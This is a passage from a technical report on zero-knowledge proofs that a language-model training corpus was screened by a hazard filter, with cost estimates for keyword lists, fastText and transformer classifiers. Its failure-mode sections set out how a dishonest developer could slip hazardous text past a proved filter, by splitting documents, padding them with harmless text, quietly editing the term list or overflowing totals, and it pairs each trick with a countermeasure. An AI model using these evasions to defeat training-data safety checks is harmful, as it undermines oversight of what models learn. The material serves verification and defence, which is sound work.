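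Sable proves its lookups with a method called LogUp. Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the values looked up, $t_1, \dots, t_M$ the rows of the table, and $m_j$ the number of times the prover uses row $j$. The prover commits to all of these, the verifier picks a random $X$, and the prover shows that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{X - a_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{m_j}{X - t_j}.$$

If some $a_i$ isn't in the table, no term on the right cancels its term on the left, and the two sides differ for almost every $X$. But the arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$, so if a cheating prover uses the same false value exactly $p$ times, that value's terms add up to zero and the equation still holds. In Sable $p$ is about 2.1 billion, and a training corpus needs trillions of lookups, so Solberg splits the lookups into groups smaller than $p$, each with its own counts $m_j$.

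### Hashed n-grams between two neighbours

An automaton is less convenient for n-gram matching, because a reference collection contains far more text than a keyword list. At 5,000 words each, the 24,453 proxy papers behind WMDP-Bio contain about 120 million runs of *n* words.

The developer can instead hash each run to a number, sort the numbers, and commit to the sorted list $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_M$, with an extra entry at each end as a limit. To prove that a run with hash $h$ is not on the list, the prover shows the two neighbours between which it would fall:

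$$t_j < h < t_{j+1}.$$

This takes one lookup to show that $t_j$ and $t_{j+1}$ are adjacent in the list, and range checks to show that both differences are positive. Without the adjacency check, the prover could choose the smallest and largest entries, and every run would appear to be missing.

The hash for this step can be a simple one. Two identical runs always have the same hash, so if the hash is missing from the list, the run is missing too. A collision can only make a harmless run look like a listed one, in which case the developer drops the document, and the claim allows that. The hash does have to be long enough to keep such accidents rare. With 64 bits, about 400 billion runs in the corpus and 120 million in the list, the expected number of accidental matches is

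$$\frac{4 \times 10^{11} \times 1.2 \times 10^{8}}{2^{64}} \approx 3.$$

With 31 bits, about one run in 18 would match by accident, and nearly every document would look hazardous.

### Hashing inside a proof

The hash that binds the text to the Merkle root can't be so simple, because the developer must be unable to find a second text with the same hash. Computing a standard hash function with this property is awkward to prove. For each 64-byte block of text, BLAKE3, for example, runs a small mixing routine 56 times. The routine adds 32-bit words, rotates their bits and combines them with XOR, which sets a bit to 1 where two words differ. A processor does each of these operations in about one instruction.

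Solberg built a way to prove BLAKE3 hashes in the same proof system as the language models. Sable's prime has only 31 bits, so a 32-bit word doesn't fit in a single value. The prover instead splits each word into four bytes and looks up every XOR in a table of all 65,536 pairs of bytes. One 64-byte hash step takes 5,344 committed values, or about 84 per byte of text. The verifier rejected a test proof in which Solberg hashed a different word from the one in the input, which is how a developer would swap one text for another.

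Some hash functions are designed for proofs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, contrast bit-oriented functions such as BLAKE3 with arithmetic-friendly ones such as Poseidon2, which work directly with the numbers a prover uses. A developer that used an arithmetic-friendly function for its Merkle tree would probably avoid most of the computation spent on hashing. But the proof would then rely on the security of a second hash function, which Solberg avoided by keeping BLAKE3 throughout.

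Proofs about encrypted traffic have the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues proved that a request did not ask for a blocked website, nearly two-thirds of the constraints came from generating the key stream for an ordinary cipher, which ties the searched text to the encrypted message, and fewer came from checking the request against the blocklist.

### Measured costs

The closest precedent for a filtering proof is a virus scan. Raymond and colleagues took the signature list of ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, and proved in zero knowledge that none of its 110,692 strings occurs in any of the 2,479 program files of a Linux system, which total 747 megabytes. The list is 18 times as long as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The automaton for matching these strings had 19 million states and 342 million transitions. The proof took 54 hours on four servers with 112 virtual processors each and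 cost $1,350. The final combined proof is about 2 megabytes and takes 6.5 seconds to verify.

The method is too expensive for a training corpus. Assuming 4.4 bytes per token, the *Deep Ignorance* corpus is about 2.4 terabytes, which is 3,200 times as much text. At the same rate, the proof would cost $4.3 million and take the four servers 20 years.

| Work | What the prover showed | Measured cost |
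|---|---|---|
| Angel and colleagues | A 128-character web-address query obeys a blocklist | 1.86 seconds on a 16-core server, against about 18 seconds with standard automata |
| Zhang and colleagues | Traffic obeys real rules against leaking data | 1 to 2 milliseconds per byte |
| Raymond and colleagues | 747 megabytes of files contain no listed string | 54 hours on four servers, or 0.26 milliseconds per byte |

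Raymond and colleagues' system needs 124 constraints per byte: 30 for the automaton, 34 for encryption and hashing with proof-friendly functions, and 60 for removing duplicates from the list of the automaton's moves. They note that newer lookup methods could replace part of this system. At a million constraints per second, the general-purpose prover that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume would need about 83,000 GPU-hours for the corpus, more than five times the computation needed to train the model.

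A zero-knowledge virtual machine proves that an ordinary program ran correctly, instruction by instruction, so the developer could use the filter's existing code instead of designing a special proof. But if the search takes ten instructions per byte, searching the corpus would take 24 trillion instructions. To finish within 1% of the training compute (156 H100-hours), the machine would have to prove about 43 million instructions per second on each GPU, and hashing would add to that work.

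### An estimate for the whole corpus

Newer provers use small numbers that suit a GPU and make each step far cheaper. Sable's unit prices give an idea of the savings.

| Step | Price on one GPU |
|---|---|
| Commit to one value | $3.9 \times 10^{-10}$ seconds |
| One lookup | $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$ seconds |
| One constraint term | $5.5 \times 10^{-11}$ seconds |
| One 64-byte BLAKE3 step | 1.3 to 2.8 microseconds |

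The first three are H100 prices from a cost model that Solberg made before building the prover. Real proofs took 1.56 to 2.45 times as long as the model's central prediction. The hashing price comes from measurements on an RTX PRO 6000, which is roughly equal to an H100 in the model. The hashing price is lowest for large batches, and the measurements leave out a final step that all batches share.

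Sable is designed for language models, and nobody has built a text filter on it, so the figures below are this report's estimates based on Sable's prices. They assume the whole corpus is retained, although the list would remove about a tenth of it.

Hashing 2.4 terabytes in blocks of 64 bytes takes

$$\frac{2.4 \times 10^{12}}{64} = 3.75 \times 10^{10} \text{ steps}.$$

At 1.3 to 2.8 microseconds each, the total is 49,000 to 105,000 seconds, or 14 to 29 GPU-hours. Padding and joining the documents into a tree add less than a tenth to this.

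For the search, assume that the prover commits to four values per byte (the normalised character, the state, a match marker and the running count), makes two lookups (one to normalise the character and one for the automaton's move) and checks ten constraint terms. The cost per byte is

$$4 \times 0.39 + 2 \times 0.15 + 10 \times 0.055 = 2.41 \text{ nanoseconds}.$$

For the corpus, this comes to 5,800 seconds, or 1.6 GPU-hours. Allowing for the model's tendency to underestimate raises this to between 2.5 and 4 GPU-hours. N-gram matching would take perhaps 6 to 9 GPU-hours, if each word needs about 35 further committed values and 20 lookups for its hash, the two neighbours and the range checks.

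Binding the text to its commitment takes several times as much compute as searching it. The whole keyword proof would take 16 to 33 GPU-hours, or 0.1 to 0.2% of the 15,600 H100-hours for one training run. That is 0.1 to 0.25 milliseconds per document, while a budget of 1% of training compute allows 1.1 milliseconds. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Solberg quotes, the proof would cost $40 to $85.

A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. The filter proof has about 88 committed values per byte, or $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ in all. One of Solberg's language-model proofs covered $6.4 \times 10^{11}$ values in 398 seconds. The filter proof is about 330 times as large, so it would take about 36 hours at the same rate.

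If a processor core scans 300 megabytes per second, running the filter without a proof takes a little over two hours and costs about 12 cents at the rate Raymond and colleagues paid for their servers. The proof costs several hundred times as much, which is affordable only because the filter is so cheap to run.

The estimate leaves out zero knowledge, which Sable does not provide. Its proofs reveal some values computed from the committed data, which a developer with secret training text can't accept. Solberg plans to wrap each proof in further proofs that hide these values, and expects the first such layer to add about 10% to a language-model proof, but has built only parts of it. Proving will therefore take more compute than estimated, though it could take several times the estimate and still fit within 1% of the training compute.

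Hashing could also take less compute. Reef avoids hashing the document inside the proof because the original commitment is already in a form the prover can use. At Sable's rates, committing to each byte once would take about a quarter of a GPU-hour for the whole corpus. But the commitment would be tied to one proof system, which the proof of training would also have to use.

### How such a proof goes wrong

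A valid proof can still cover a slightly different filter from the one the developer tested, most likely because the two handle text differently. "Filoviruses" is on the *Deep Ignorance* list, but text extracted from a PDF often contains "ﬁ" as a single joined character, so a search for the separate letters "f" and "i" will miss the word. An accented letter can be one character or two, some Cyrillic letters look identical to Latin ones, and soft hyphens are invisible. If the production filter normalizes all of these and the proved version handles only plain English letters, the proved version will pass documents that the production filter would flag, and its recall may be lower than the published figure.

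Converting all the text inside the proof is difficult because some conversions change its length. For example, the German "ß" becomes "ss", so positions in the original and normalised text no longer match. The developer could avoid this by converting the whole corpus to a standard form before committing to it and training on it. With either method, the developer should measure recall on the exact version of the filter that it proves.

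The prover can also introduce errors by splitting a long document into chunks. If the automaton restarts at each chunk, the filter misses any term that straddles a boundary. Raymond and colleagues split their files into 1-megabyte chunks and proved that the final state of each chunk was the initial state of the next. A filter with a two-hit rule also has to carry the hit count from chunk to chunk, or a document with one hit in each of ten chunks would pass.

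A dishonest developer can exploit the same rule by choosing what counts as a document. A paper with ten listed terms fails the filter, but if the developer splits it into ten "documents" with one term each, they all pass and the model still trains on every word. The verifier therefore needs a rule for where documents begin and end, or a limit on hits that also applies across neighbouring documents.

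The list may also be faulty, and a commitment to a secret list doesn't show what is on it. Altering one row in the automaton's table can disable a term by sending the search back to the start just before the match. Anyone can rebuild the table from a public list and compare commitments, but if the list is secret, someone the verifier trusts must read it, rebuild the table and sign the result.

Even an honest developer will edit the list. Raymond and colleagues dropped 8,553 very short strings from the ClamAV signatures because they would have caused false alarms. That was reasonable for a virus scan, but a developer could claim the same reason for dropping terms that flag text it wants to keep. An auditor should see the deleted terms as well as the final list.

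## Proving a fastText or other linear classifier

A linear classifier has positive weights for words typical of hazardous documents and negative weights for words typical of harmless ones. With only two classes, the developer can do nearly all of fastText's arithmetic once, before making any proof. This makes the filter easier to prove than one might expect from its long vectors and probability output, which a keyword list doesn't have.

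### How fastText scores a document

Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, describe a method with four steps.

1. Split the text into words, and list every pair of neighbouring words as well.
2. Look up a vector (10 numbers in some of their experiments) for each word and each pair.
3. Average the vectors.
4. Multiply the average by a small matrix to get one score per class, and convert the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax.

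A corpus contains too many different word pairs for each to have its own vector, so fastText hashes each pair to one of a fixed number of buckets. All pairs in a bucket share a vector. Joulin and colleagues used 10 million buckets, and fastText's *List of options* gives 2 million as the default. In Facebook's source code, words seen in training have their own vectors and only pairs go into buckets.

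Word pairs are optional, but they capture some word order, and adding them improved accuracy by 1 to 4% in Joulin and colleagues' sentiment tests. The fastText filter that Chen and colleagues tried on weapons text used word pairs and had two classes. It did less well than the neural classifiers.

### One number per word or pair

Suppose a document has $N$ features (words and pairs) with vectors $a_1, \dots, a_N$. Let $b_H$ and $b_S$ be the rows of the final matrix for "hazardous" and "harmless". The two scores are

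$$z_H = b_H \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i, \qquad z_S = b_S \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i,$$

and softmax gives the probability of hazard as

$$p = \frac{e^{z_H}}{e^{z_H} + e^{z_S}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_H - z_S)}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, and it is an average of single numbers:

$$z_H - z_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i, \qquad \text{where } w_i = (b_H - b_S) \cdot a_i.$$

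The weight $w_i$ is the same in every document, so the developer can compute it once for each word and bucket and then discard the vectors. Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, proved more generally that a fastText classifier with $m$ classes never needs more than $m - 1$ numbers per feature. A two-class model with 10 million buckets and 10 numbers in each shrinks from 100 million numbers to 10 million without changing its classifications. *Private Embedding Lookup with Encrypted Compact Queries under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) merges the vectors with the final layer in much the same way to classify encrypted text.

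The softmax drops out too. Since $p$ rises with the difference, a threshold $\tau$ on the probability is equivalent to a threshold $\theta = \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$ on the average weight. A document stays if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \le N\theta.$$

As an example with made-up weights, if the vector for "toxin" in the text "the toxin binds cell receptors" is $(2, 1)$, $b_H = (1, 0.5)$ and $b_S = (-0.5, 1)$, then the weight of "toxin" is $(b_H - b_S) \cdot (2, 1) = (1.5, -0.5) \cdot (2, 1) = 2.5$.

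| Word | Weight | Pair | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | −0.5 | the toxin | 0.3 |
| toxin | 2.5 | toxin binds | 1.6 |
| binds | 0.6 | binds cell | 0.4 |
| cell | −0.2 | cell receptors | −1.6 |
| receptors | −0.4 | | |

The nine weights add up to 2.7, so the average is 0.3 and $p$ is 0.574. At a threshold of 0.5, $\theta$ is 0, and the filter removes the text because 2.7 is more than 0. At a threshold of 0.6, $N\theta$ is about 3.65, so the filter keeps it.

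The proof needs one weight lookup per word and per word pair, a running total, and one comparison per document. The developer can subtract the threshold $\theta$ from every weight in advance so that the prover doesn't have to count features. A document then stays if its total is at most 0.

The same shortcut works for other linear classifiers. *Pretzel* (2016), a paper on an encrypted email system that can still filter spam, notes that these classifiers all perform similar linear operations once trained. Some count a repeated word only once, so the prover also has to show that it skipped the repeats.

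### An estimate for the whole corpus

Nobody seems to have published a proof of a fastText filter, so these figures are estimates. Like the keyword estimate, they use the rates from Solberg's Sable prover and leave out the overhead of zero knowledge.

The prover has to turn each word into a bucket number. This takes the least work if the developer trains the classifier with a hash that is easy to prove, such as one that multiplies the running value by a constant and adds the next character, all modulo Sable's prime. The hash of a pair can combine the hashes of its two words in the same way. If single words also go into buckets, the prover never has to show that an unfamiliar word is missing from the vocabulary.

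Reading the text then costs about as much per byte as it does for a keyword list, 2.41 nanoseconds, with the running hash in place of the automaton's state. Suppose that each word, together with the pair it completes, adds ten committed values, four lookups and ten constraint terms:

$$10 \times 0.39 + 4 \times 0.15 + 10 \times 0.055 = 5.05 \text{ nanoseconds}.$$

For 2.4 trillion bytes and about 400 billion words, the total is

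$$2.4 \times 10^{12} \times 2.41 \times 10^{-9} + 4 \times 10^{11} \times 5.05 \times 10^{-9} \approx 7{,}800 \text{ seconds},$$

or 2.2 GPU-hours. Allowing for the cost model's tendency to underestimate raises this to between 3.4 and 5.3.

Xia and colleagues point out that lookups also take more computation as the table grows, but the table's size adds little here. The 800 billion lookups fill roughly 750 of Sable's groups of about a billion each, and committing to all the groups' counts for 10 million rows takes about three seconds.

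| Filter | Search or scoring | Binding the text to its commitment | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 2.5–4 | 14–29 | 16–33 |
| Linear classifier, hash chosen for the prover | 3.4–5.3 | 14–29 | 17–34 |
| Linear classifier, fastText's own hash | 14–21 | 14–29 | 28–50 |

Proving a linear classifier therefore takes almost the same amount of compute as proving a keyword list, 0.1 to 0.2% of what training uses. If the developer replaced BLAKE3 with a commitment that takes little compute to prove, both proofs would take less compute, but the relative gap between them would be wider.

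### Proving fastText unchanged

The last row of the table is for a developer who wants to prove an existing fastText model without retraining it. FastText's word hash applies an XOR and a 32-bit multiplication to every byte, so the prover has to work byte by byte, as with BLAKE3. The pair hash multiplies 64-bit numbers. The estimate assumes about ten extra committed values and nine lookups per byte, and 40 of each per pair.

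The proof also has to reproduce an oddity in fastText's hash, which treats each byte as a signed number, according to the documentation for Text, an open-source library that copies the hash bit for bit. This makes no difference for plain English letters, but a proof that used unsigned bytes would look up the wrong bucket for most pairs containing an accented letter.

A more serious problem is that fastText stops reading at the first line break. If the developer forgets to replace line breaks with spaces, the filter scores only the title of many web pages. The proof would still be valid, because it would correctly show that every title passed. FastText also skips any word that begins with the prefix it uses for class labels, so a verifier should check that the corpus doesn't contain that prefix.

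Averaging creates another loophole, different from the document splitting that can get past a keyword list. A dishonest developer can get a hazardous document past a linear classifier by adding harmless text, which lowers the average weight. Suppose $\theta$ is 0 and a hazardous page of 500 words has an average weight of 1. Adding 1,000 words of harmless text with an average weight of −0.5 brings the overall average down to 0, and the page stays. Spammers have used this trick, and *Pretzel* mentions an early spam filter designed to catch short messages hidden in long, ordinary text. A hazard filter can instead score every stretch of, say, 200 words separately and remove the document if any stretch fails. This adds one comparison per stretch, which takes very little computation.

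### Rounding the weights

The prover works with whole numbers, so the developer multiplies every weight by a fixed scale and rounds the result. If the weights lie between −20 and 20 and each gets 16 bits, the gap between neighbouring values is $\delta = 40/65{,}536 \approx 0.0006$. Rounding changes each weight, and therefore their average, by at most $\delta/2$, however long the document is. With a threshold of 0.5, rounding can change the classification only of documents with a probability between about 0.4999 and 0.5001.

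The developer can make sure that rounding never weakens the filter by lowering $\theta$ by $\delta/2$. If the original average is above $\theta$, the rounded average $\frac{1}{N}\sum \hat{w}_i$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{w}_i \ge \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i - \frac{\delta}{2} > \theta - \frac{\delta}{2},$$

so the rounded filter removes everything that the original removes, plus a few borderline documents.

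Comparing the two versions' decisions on the whole corpus is still worthwhile. FastText is fast enough for this. Joulin and colleagues used it to sort half a million sentences into 312,000 classes in under a minute. More than a handful of mismatches would point to a bug, such as a wrong hash or a missed line break. Because the claim allows extra removals, the developer can drop every document that either version flags.

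With 16-bit weights, the total for a very long document could exceed half of Sable's prime after about 32,000 features, or 16,000 words. A large positive total could then look negative, so a hazardous book would pass the filter. Developers can avoid this by scoring the document in short sections or by keeping the total in two parts.

### Published proofs of classical classifiers

The closest measurement is in *FairZK* (2025), which is about proving that a secret model treats groups of people fairly. As a baseline, it proves a model's output on every record in a dataset, and one of the models it uses is logistic regression, a linear classifier.

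| Work | Model | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FairZK* | Logistic regression, 38 inputs | One core of an M3 laptop | 5.37 seconds for 45,222 records |
| *FairZK* | Three-layer neural network, 128 units per hidden layer | Same | 40.3 seconds for the same records |
| Wang and Hoang | Linear compression of 750 inputs to between 33 and 57 | One core of a 2020 laptop | About 17 seconds per record |
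| Wang and Hoang | Support vector machine, 54 to 1,061 support vectors | Same | 142 to 339 seconds per record |

The logistic regression took about 3 microseconds per weight applied. At that rate, one laptop core could handle the corpus's 800 billion words and pairs in 29 days. This figure leaves out hashing the text and finding the words, and fetching weights from a large table would take longer, but it supports the estimate that the scoring itself takes little compute.

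The other two rows come from *ezDPS* (Wang and Hoang, 2022), an older system for heart-signal and image data built on slower elliptic-curve cryptography. It proved each record separately, repeating all the fixed work of a proof each time. Rounding also lowered the pipeline's accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points in many of the tests, probably because errors passed through several stages.

*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) uses a proof structured much like one for a linear filter. To test whether a text was in a model's training data, it looks up a value for each token, adds up the lowest ones and publishes a decision. The proof takes a few seconds regardless of the text's length, while general-purpose virtual machines have a fixed overhead of about 25 seconds. Even at one second per document, proving the *Deep Ignorance* corpus would take 16 years, so a developer has to prove many documents in each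 batch.

Wang and Hoang also showed how to prove a secret model's accuracy on a public labelled dataset, and tested this on 64 images. A developer with a secret hazard filter could prove its recall on a labelled test set in the same way.

*Fast Privacy-Preserving Text Classification based on Secure Multiparty Computation* (2021) presents a protocol that lets one party's spam filter classify another party's text message in about 0.02 seconds on average, without either party seeing the words in the other's message or filter. A regulator could use a similar protocol to keep a filter secret from the developer, but the protocol doesn't show that the text came from a committed corpus.

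### What breaks the shortcut

Some classical classifiers don't reduce to one weight per feature. Wang and Hoang's support vector machine doesn't, because it compares each input with every support vector (a stored training example) and applies a non-linear function to the result. A support vector machine without that function is linear and can be reduced to one weight per feature.

Some fastText models also use subwords, which are short runs of characters within a word. Subwords let the model score a word it has never seen, such as a new spelling of a pathogen's name. A ten-letter word has 34 subwords of three to six characters, counting the marker fastText adds at each end. For each word in the vocabulary, the developer can add up the subword weights in advance and store the total and the number of subwords in one table row, so that only unknown words need a lookup for every subword. Subwords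 are off by default when fastText trains a classifier.

Adding classes increases the number of weights per feature. A filter with separate labels for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and harmless text needs four. If it keeps a document only when "harmless" has the highest score, the prover makes four comparisons and still avoids computing the softmax. If the threshold applies to the combined probability of the four hazardous classes, the prover has to compute exponentials, but only four per document.

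The shortcut doesn't work for a linear classifier that scores a document vector produced by a transformer. The transformer's vector for "toxin" depends on the words around it, so its weight can't be computed in advance and stored in a table. Embeddings that give each word one fixed vector don't have this problem.

The developer has to prove both the filter's simple last layer and the network that produces the embedding, because a developer who could choose the embedding freely could make any document pass. If the embedding came from the ModernBERT-Large network that O'Brien and colleagues used, the last layer would take about a thousand multiplications per document, and the network would take more than 400 billion.

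## Proving a neural classifier

A general-purpose prover that handles a million constraints per second would need about 450 days to prove that ModernBERT-Large ran correctly on one document of average length. Specialised provers would probably need 0.2 to 3 seconds. They prove whole matrix products at once with a method called sumcheck, and spend most of their time on the steps between the products.

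### How sumcheck works

Sumcheck, which dates from 1992, lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover claims that the dot product of the lists $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ and $(2, 5, 3, 6)$ is 45. Label the four positions with pairs of bits $(x, y)$: $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Two formulas then reproduce the lists:

$$A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y, \qquad B(x, y) = 2 + x + 3y.$$

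The formulas also have values at points that aren't in the lists, such as $(3, 4)$, and sumcheck makes use of these.

1. The prover adds up $A \cdot B$ over both values of $y$ but leaves $x$ as a variable, and sends the result, $s_1(X) = 12 + 17X + 4X^2$. The verifier checks that $s_1(0) + s_1(1) = 12 + 33 = 45$.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 3, and computes $s_1(3) = 99$. The prover now has to show that $A(3,0)B(3,0) + A(3,1)B(3,1) = 99$.
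3. The prover sends $s_2(Y) = A(3,Y)\,B(3,Y) = 35 + 26Y + 3Y^2$. The verifier checks that $s_2(0) + s_2(1) = 35 + 64 = 99$.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, and computes $s_2(4) = 187$. The prover uses its commitments to the two lists to prove that $A(3,4) = 11$ and $B(3,4) = 17$. Since $11 \times 17 = 187$, the verifier accepts.

A prover who claims that the sum is 46 has to send a false polynomial in the first round, such as $12 + 18X + 4X^2$. At 3 this polynomial equals 102 instead of the correct 99, so the prover has to lie again in the next round, and the final check against the committed values fails. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, and real systems choose the random numbers from a set so large that choosing one of those points is practically impossible. Each round halves the number of terms, so a list of a million numbers takes 20 rounds.

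### Matrix products

A matrix product $C = AB$ contains many dot products, but the verifier can check them all together. It picks random lists of numbers $u$ and $v$ and uses them to collapse $C$ to a single number:

$$u^{\mathsf T} C\, v = (u^{\mathsf T} A)(B v).$$

The right-hand side is one dot product, which sumcheck can prove. If any entry of $C$ is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ.

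This saves a great deal of work. ModernBERT-Large represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers. Multiplying the lists for a document of 1,100 tokens by a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix takes 1.15 billion multiplications. The prover would have to do these once even without a proof, to get the answer. Computing $u^{\mathsf T} A$ and $Bv$ for the proof takes about 2.2 million more.

About half of those 2.2 million multiplications are used to collapse the weight matrix, however short the document is. Proving the product for a single token would take about as many multiplications as computing it, so a developer should prove many tokens together.

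### The steps between the products

Sumcheck works on sums of products, but a transformer also has steps that aren't sums of products.

- Attention compares tokens with one another and gives each pair a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights with an exponential and a division.
- Normalisation rescales each token's list of numbers by dividing it by a square root.
- Activation functions bend individual values along a curve.
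- Rounding brings the results of a matrix product back to a small size, since a sum of products of 8-bit numbers can need 30 bits.

The prover handles these steps value by value. In Solberg's Sable, for instance, each attention score requires one committed value, one lookup and two constraint terms. The prover must commit to the rounded result of a matrix product, but not separately to the exact sums inside it.

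Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model with 32.5 billion parameters, makes 108 billion lookups, or 26 million per token. That is about one lookup per token for every 1,200 parameters. Even so, Solberg found that commitments, lookups and constraint terms account for almost all of the prover's work.

### The fall in cost since 2024

Solberg compares provers that ran different models by dividing each proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. The result is in picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. At 1 picosecond per parameter per token, proving that a model with a billion parameters read 1,000 tokens takes one second. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, Solberg counts just those.

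| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMa-2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 16.2 billion active | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 0.56 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
| Sable | Same | 4 × 4,096 | 253 s | 0.48 |
| Sable | Same | 16,384 | 398 s | 0.75 |

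The proving cost fell by a factor of 40 to 64 in two years. Part of the drop comes from hardware, since Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the one zkLLM used. Another part comes from Sable's smaller prime. Its 31-bit numbers each fit in one machine word, whereas a processor has to handle zkLLM's numbers, which are about 255 bits, in pieces.

FlashProve, from Anthropic, matches Sable's proving time while also hiding the weights. Its time per prompt depends heavily on batching. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on another way to check a language model's output, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds for a single 1,024-token prompt, or about 3.6 picoseconds per parameter and token. In a batch of 24, each prompt takes 9.3 seconds.

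Solberg ran all 64 layers of the Qwen model on one RTX PRO 6000. The proving overhead is 41- to 50-fold relative to ordinary runs of the same integer model, and about 90-fold relative to a well-optimised engine running an 8-bit floating-point version. Each proof is 135 to 346 mebibytes and takes 19 to 40 seconds to check on one processor core.

### Why small classifiers cost more per parameter

These proving times come from models far larger than any practical filter. A layer that turns a list of $w$ numbers into another list of $w$ numbers has $w^2$ weights but only $w$ results to round and look up, so a network with a smaller $w$ needs more lookups per parameter. The lists in Qwen2.5-32B have 5,120 numbers, five times as many as in ModernBERT-Large. If lookups and commitments determine the proving time, ModernBERT-Large should take about five times as long per parameter, or 2.4 to 3.75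 picoseconds.

Sable's results for Qwen3-30B-A3B support this. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has 128 sub-networks, and each token passes through 8 of them. The model's lists have 2,048 numbers, and each sub-network is only 768 wide. Solberg measured 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds per active parameter per token.

Part of that proving time is specific to mixture-of-experts models, because the proof has to cover all 30.5 billion committed weights even though each token uses only 3.3 billion. One sequence of 4,096 tokens took 84.7 seconds and four took 181.9, so each extra sequence added about 32 seconds to this fixed work. That is 2.4 picoseconds per active parameter per token, which matches the lower end of the estimate from width.

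In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) timed proofs for smaller models on 512 tokens. The proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, or roughly 50 to 105 picoseconds per parameter per token for the small models and 20 for the large one. The timings cover the main operations rather than a complete proof, and the work on the weights is spread over only 512 tokens, so the absolute times are a poor guide to a corpus-sized batch. But they show the same pattern, with small models taking three to five times as long per parameter.

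GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, is close in size to the original BERT and uses much the same operations. Qu, Sun and colleagues present a prover in *zkGPT* that, according to Solberg, takes 21.8 seconds for this model on a 16-core processor. At that speed, one such processor would take about 345 years to prove the results for the 499 million documents in the *Deep Ignorance* corpus. DeepProve, a prover for complete language models, took just over 100 seconds for GPT-2 Small in the tests for *Bits Under ZK-LLM*.

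The DeepProve tests also show that fixed work can take up most of the time in a small proof. Enlarging two kinds of lookup table from 65,536 rows to 16.8 million raised the time to 266 seconds, even though the number of lookups stayed at 823,000. A proof covering thousands of documents would spread the work for the tables across all of them.

Unlike these language models, BERT and ModernBERT are encoders, the type of transformer used for classification. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, but an encoder also compares it with later ones. This doubles the number of attention scores to prove for a text of a given length, but most web pages are short enough to offset the increase. In a document of 1,100 tokens, each token has at most 1,100 scores per attention head, compared with an average of about 2,050 in Sable's test with 4,096 tokens.

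### Why proofs use whole numbers

Neural networks normally run in floating point, which stores a number as a few digits and an exponent. To add two such numbers, a processor shifts the digits of one until the exponents match, adds the digits, shifts the result back and rounds it. A proof of the addition must check each step. With whole numbers, the prover can multiply and add exactly, then round once at the end of a dot product.

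*Bits Under ZK-LLM* compares whole-number and floating-point proofs for one block of Qwen2.5-14B, covering only the block's seven weight matrices and a single token. The whole-number proof took 95.46 seconds. The floating-point proof would have taken an estimated 33.87 hours, almost 1,300 times as long, and used 73 to 139 times as much memory. The team estimated the time by proving eight columns of each matrix and scaling up. Neither time predicts how long a filter's proof would take, because a proof for one token can't spread the work on the block's 275 million weights across many tokens.

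Converting a network to whole numbers changes its output, so the developer has to choose the number format carefully. In the same study, storing weights in 8 bits did little damage, but storing the values passed between layers in 8 bits raised most models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict text, more than tenfold. Most models needed 12 or 14 bits. The extra bits added almost no proving time, because the number of operations stays the same until the values become too large for the prime.

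Lookup tables can do even more damage. One table in Qwen2.5-7B covered inputs from 0 to about 65,461 with 65,536 rows, so neighbouring rows were almost 1 apart. Two-thirds of the inputs were so small that they used the row for zero. Tables like this one raised the model's perplexity about 1,500-fold, and a finer table for that operation alone removed nearly all of the increase. A proof would not reveal such a fault, even if the fault made a classifier give nearly every document the same score.

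Sable uses 8-bit values without such a collapse, partly because it chooses a separate scale for each token's list of numbers in many places. It still loses some accuracy:

| Test of Qwen2.5-32B | Original | Sable's whole-number version |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 5.151 | 5.580 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 88.6% | 88.0% |

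The two versions choose the same next token 86.3% of the time. Solberg traced a little over a third of the loss in perplexity to the 8-bit numbers that attention uses to compare tokens. Using 12 bits there would recover that share, but proving would take an estimated 30 to 68% longer.

### A threshold near zero

A filter chooses between two classes instead of 152,000 tokens, so the problem is probably smaller than 86.3% agreement suggests. The size of the errors in the scores is more informative. On MMLU, Sable's version changed the gap between the top two answers by about 2 on the log-odds scale, where a probability $p$ becomes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Some filters might do better, particularly if the developer trains the classifier with the rounding already in place.

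A threshold of 0.0105 is $-4.55$ on this scale. The table shows how much an error can change the score of a document whose correct score is exactly the threshold.

| Error in log-odds | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.0105 |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 0.475 to 0.525 | 0.0095 to 0.0116 |
| ±0.5 | 0.378 to 0.622 | 0.0064 to 0.0172 |
| ±2 | 0.119 to 0.881 | 0.0014 to 0.0727 |

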